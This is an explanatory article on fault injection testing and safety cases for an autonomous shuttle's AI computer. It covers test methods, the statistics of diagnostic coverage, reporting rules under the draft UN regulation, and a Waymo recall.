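| Simulated chip circuits | High for the chip, but without a vehicle around it | Very slow | Needs the chip's design files and a lot of computing |
| Software | Moderate, because it imitates the effects of hardware faults | Thousands of runs a day | Low |
| Running machine | High for timing, wiring and brakes | Minutes per fault | Needs a prototype and a closed track |
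| Particle beam on a real chip | Highest for soft errors | Many errors an hour, but in places nobody chose | High, and beam time is scarce |

In a circuit simulation, engineers can disturb any part of a chip in any clock cycle. Tyagi and colleagues found the vulnerable traversal unit in Arm's processor this way. But if the simulator runs 1,000 cycles a second, simulating one second of work by a 500 MHz chip takes almost six days. Engineers can therefore simulate single runs of the network, but simulating a drive through town would take too long.

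Software injection is fast enough to test whole drives, but the faults it injects can be unrealistically simple. Flipping one number in memory is easy, whereas a real fault in a control unit can skip steps or corrupt thousands of numbers at once. The results may also depend on the computer running the test. Hawkins's worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a requirement to identify the differences between the development environment and the one in which the AI system will run, and to assess their effects. Results from an office workstation with different arithmetic hardware therefore need some confirmation on the shuttle's own chip.

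A particle beam provides a check on the fault model, because real particles do the damage. ChipIR, a beamline at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in England, delivers about 5 million high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per second. The usual reference figure for sea level is 13 per hour, so an hour in the beam corresponds to about 158,000 years on the road. Suppose the shuttle's chip produces 20 wrong trajectories in that hour. The estimated failure rate is:

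20 errors / (1.8 × 10¹⁰ neutrons per cm²) × 13 neutrons per cm² per hour ≈ 14 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 14 FIT

With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to 22 FIT, so this test could not show whether the chip meets a 10 FIT limit. The beam also can't reproduce ageing, loose connectors or software mistakes.

### How many faults are enough

Small differences in coverage have a large effect on a vehicle with two channels. Forrai and colleagues give the reliability of such a design, in which diagnostics must identify and disconnect the faulty channel, as:

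*R*ₛ = *R*² + 2*cR*(1 − *R*)

Here *R* is the probability that one channel survives a given period, and *c* is the diagnostic coverage. The formula assumes the circuit that switches between channels never fails. If *R* is 99.9%, perfect coverage gives the pair a failure probability of one in a million. Coverage of 99.9% triples that probability, and coverage of 99% makes it 21 times as high.

To show 99% coverage, the engineers draw dangerous faults at random and count the misses. If the true coverage were only 99%, the chance of catching *n* faults without a miss would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 faults without a miss support a coverage of at least 99% with 95% confidence. In general:

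*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*c*)

| Coverage to support | Dangerous faults needed, with no miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 29,956 |

A single miss raises the requirement for 99% to 473 faults. The engineers must choose the sample size beforehand, because testing until the result looks good would invalidate the confidence figure. If they repair the check after a miss, they need a new sample.

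Most random faults are harmless, so the campaign takes much longer. About 2% of bit flips changed the answers of Geissler and colleagues' classifiers. If the same share is dangerous here, the engineers need about 15,000 unprotected runs to find 299 dangerous faults. At one minute per simulated drive, that takes ten days on one computer, and the larger sample needed for 99.9% takes more than three months.

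### What the sample represents

The 299 faults support a claim only about the population the engineers sampled. For example, they give no evidence about double bit flips if the engineers sampled only single flips, or about winter driving if all the samples came from dry summer drives.

The sample also has to reflect how often each fault occurs. The AI computer from the earlier example has 900 FIT in memory and 100 FIT in the processing circuits, and its checks catch 99.9% and 87% of these faults respectively. Drawing faults from the two parts in proportion to their FIT rates gives an average coverage of 98.6%. Drawing half from each part gives 93.5%, and testing only the memory gives 99.9%.

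Engineers can list the possible hardware faults. The shuttle's 100 megabytes of weights, for example, contain 800 million bits, and each is about equally likely to flip. But engineers don't know every situation in which the network makes a dangerous mistake. If they did, they could train the network on those situations.

Testers also can't inject a misjudgement directly. They can add fog to a picture, but then they have chosen the cause. They can also delete a pedestrian from the network's list of detected objects and see whether another check reacts. This tests the response well but probably overstates how reliably the monitor would detect a real misjudgement. Low sun that hides a real pedestrian from the network may also blind the camera that the monitor uses, whereas deleting an entry leaves the monitor's picture clear.

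Even a well-chosen sample loses its value when the network changes. The UN rules are written for driving software that doesn't keep learning in the vehicle, according to the law firm Bennett Jones' summary, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If it did, the test results would describe a network that no longer existed. Engineers still need to repeat the tests after each update, because Terrosi and colleagues found that further training can weaken a monitor.

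### Faults in complete driving and flying systems

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues injected faults into complete driving software from Nvidia and Baidu, running in simulators. Several weeks of random injection found no fault that endangered the vehicle. They then built a statistical model of how the software's variables affect one another and used it to predict which faults would use up the vehicle's safety margin at a particular moment. This search found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours.

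The random result alone could have been mistaken for proof of safety. If 30,000 runs with random bit flips in the shuttle's weights produced no dangerous result, the engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than one flip in 10,000 is dangerous. Nearly 80,000 of the 800 million bits could still be dangerous. Engineers can't use the 561 faults to estimate how common dangerous faults are, because the researchers selected them for being dangerous. A project needs random injection to estimate coverage and a targeted search to find the weak spots.

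Hsiao, Wan and colleagues did similar experiments on a simulated drone in *MAVFI* (2023). They injected brief faults into perception, planning and control, and measured the effect on whole flights, including flight time and the share of missions completed. Faults in planning and control did more harm than faults in visual perception, probably because a detection from the next image soon replaces a wrong one, while fewer later stages can correct a wrong plan or motor command.

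The researchers then added detectors that looked for abnormal values between these stages and triggered a recalculation. In the best case, a small neural network used as the detector recovered every flight that would otherwise have failed, and added less than 0.01% to the computing time. This result doesn't show what share of faults the detector catches in general, and a real drone would also be subject to vibration, wind and sensor noise. But the experiment does measure whether the machine completes its task safely after a fault, which is what matters for the supervising controller.

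### Breaking the warning chain

A check can catch every injected fault while the warning still fails to stop the vehicle. The engineers therefore also have to damage the chain behind the check:

| Test | What the engineers do | What the shuttle should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled detector | Switch off the memory check, then corrupt a weight | Catch the effect with another check |
| Late warning | Hold back the message by 10 ms, then 20 ms, and so on | Brake within 500 ms for delays of up to 120 ms |
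| Lost warning | Disconnect the error pin and the message link, separately and together | Treat the silence as a fault |
| False alarms | Send warnings without a fault, with a real one among them | Avoid needless emergency stops but respond to the real warning |
| Failed supervising controller | Cut its power in one test and freeze its program in another | Stop under the AI computer's control |

Disabling detectors one at a time also shows how much they overlap. The earlier estimate for the shuttle's processing circuits did not determine the overlap between the activation limits and the frame comparison. Testing each check separately on the same 1,000 faults would show how many escape both.

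The engineers can measure the response time by recording the injection trigger, the error pin and the brake pressure on one device. Separate logs are less reliable because two computers' clocks may differed by several milliseconds. The engineers can also inject faults at random times to avoid biasing the result. If every fault occurs 1 ms before a check, three failing checks take 101 ms, but if a fault occurs just after a check, they take nearly 150 ms.

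The recorder should keep running until the shuttle has stopped. The 500 ms limit covers only the start of emergency operation, and a test that ends there would miss a fallback controller that brakes promptly but releases the brakes a second later.

### From test results to a safety case

The engineers combine their results in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. Under the draft UN rules, authorities would assess whether the test environments and evidence, including simulations, are suitable, and could ask for more tests, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under EU law, manufacturers are also expected to provide documentation, and the European Commission wants it to show that the system is free from unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime.

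Part of the shuttle's safety case might contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would contradict it in service |
|---|---|---|
| The checks catch at least 99% of dangerous memory faults | 299 random injections without a miss | Undetected memory faults |
| The brakes respond within 500 ms | Timed injections at random moments | A recorded response of 520 ms |
| False alarms occur less than once per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours of driving without one | Several needless stops in a month |
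| The network detects people in snow | Labelled winter pictures | A near miss on a snowy street |

Gaps can form where one team's argument relies on another's. Hawkins builds his argument for the stop-sign detector in fragments, one for each stage of development, and leaves hardware faults to a separate argument. This division is sensible, but someone has to confirm that the separate argument exists and covers the same chip. In his example, the developers must also tell the designers of the surrounding system where the network fails to meet its requirements. The supervising controller's designers need to know about these failures because their controller has to catch them.

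Car makers dispute how far authorities should examine such arguments. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry association, supported adoption of the UN text but objected that its validation rules give no benchmark for sufficient testing. It also argued that reviewing a company's internal processes doesn't establish a minimum level of safety. The first objection is reasonable, because the formula for 299 faults provides a benchmark when engineers can define the population, but nobody has an equivalent for an open road. Some of the UN requirements also have no provision for assessing them, according to a British paper of October 2026 summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

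### Correcting the case with field data

Field data can show that a coverage claim is wrong even after it has passed its tests. The fleet of 1,000 shuttles is expected to have about six dangerous computer faults a year. If coverage is 99%, the chance of missing at least one of the six is about 6%, and the chance of missing two or more is about 0.15%. One miss in a year would justify an investigation, and two would be strong evidence against the claim.

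A missed fault leaves no warning in the log, so the operator has to look for it, for example by comparing each shuttle's weights with a stored copy every night before reloading them.

Forrai and colleagues analysed older field reports of disengagements, in which a test vehicle returns to manual driving. Test drivers initiated 89% of them and the automated systems only 11%. The systems may have overlooked many of the problems that led drivers to take over, but drivers also take over as a precaution, so 89% is not the share of dangerous problems the systems missed. The companies' figures were also hard to compare. Cruise reported one disengagement per 95,901 miles and Apple one per 21 miles, a difference that probably reflects what each company counted as well as how its cars drove.

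The California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) is a form for reporting system failures that affect the driving task. Companies give the date, time and position of each failure and select one or more of nine categories of cause, including software, hardware, weather and loss of communication. A network that overlooks a person would presumably count as a software issue, as would a crashed program, so the DMV couldn't distinguish misjudgements from ordinary bugs by category alone.

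Finding the cause of a failure may become harder if one model does everything from perception to driving decisions. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan has asked the UN negotiators to consider such systems separately because of doubts about reproducing their behaviour and investigating their accidents. These systems also give engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect, and so fewer places to inject a fault or install a check.

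Regulators can look for warning signs before crashes happen. A European Commission study, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested such signs on data from 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. The data came from human drivers, so the thresholds may need adjusting for automated vehicles. For the shuttle, a falling margin between response time and the 500 ms limit could be an equally useful early sign.

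### Which failures the UN rules cover

According to Bennett Jones, the UN rules require manufacturers to report critical events promptly, send follow-up reports within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain. Manufacturers must also report failures that compromise the vehicle's ability to perform the driving task, but negotiators have not agreed on exactly which failures this covers.

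One dispute is about lost redundancy. If one of two steering motors fails and the other still steers normally, the vehicle can perform the whole driving task but has no backup. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an August 2026 proposal would revise the guidance on lost redundancy and replace a reference to any actuator failure with hardware failures that compromise a feature's ability to perform the entire driving task. Under a narrow reading of the new wording, the failed steering motor might not be reportable.

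The narrow reading would keep serious failures from getting lost among harmless ones. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation similarly argues that the reporting thresholds in general are too broad. It notes that a minor sensor fault can require a tow truck, and that US manufacturers already report through other systems. But those systems may not fill this gap. NHTSA asked in 2026 to renew a streamlined version of its incident reporting for automated vehicles, which centres on crashes.

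Lost redundancy is also some of the best evidence about whether a safety case is right. The fleet of 1,000 shuttles would have about 58 main-channel failures a year. If every shuttle could finish its journey on another channel, the narrow reading might lead to no reports, even if failures tripled. A yearly count of lost backups would show the increase without requiring an urgent report for each one.

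According to GlobalAutoRegs, SAE proposed that performance problems should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of their frequency and severity. That would filter out trivial deviations, but a rare and dangerous mistake may not recur often enough for a frequency analysis. GlobalAutoRegs also reports SAE's comment that the regulation doesn't require a report of a failed fallback when a vehicle stops in an unsafe place, as long as it reaches its mitigated risk condition. A shuttle that stopped on a level crossing could therefore be exempt from this reporting requirement.

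The guidance is meant to explain these duties without adding new ones. Negotiators plan to discuss it in November 2026 and possibly adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), so Regulation No. 185 could take effect before the guidance is final. The European Commission has proposed measurable criteria for reportable events, a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, and a formal process for using field findings to trigger corrective action and a review of the approval.

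### A recall after an undetected misjudgement

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley. The following month, Waymo recalled 672 vehicles. Waymo told NHTSA in its recall report that the software could assign a low "damage score" to a pole or similar object, and that the car could then hit the object if it stood in the car's intended path and the map showed no hard road edge in front of it. Waymo corrected the scoring and updated the map.

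The recall report describes no broken hardware, so the case is more like the shuttle's misjudgements than its memory faults. The error was in every car with that software, unlike a random fault in one chip, so one low-speed collision led to a recall of the whole fleet. Cruise's recall the year before also followed from a misclassification.

An independent check that brakes for any solid object in the path would probably have stopped the Waymo car, whatever damage score the software had assigned. Engineers can use fault injection to test whether a car depends on the damage score alone. They would assign low scores to bollards, walls and parked trailers in a simulator and record whether any other check stops the car in time.
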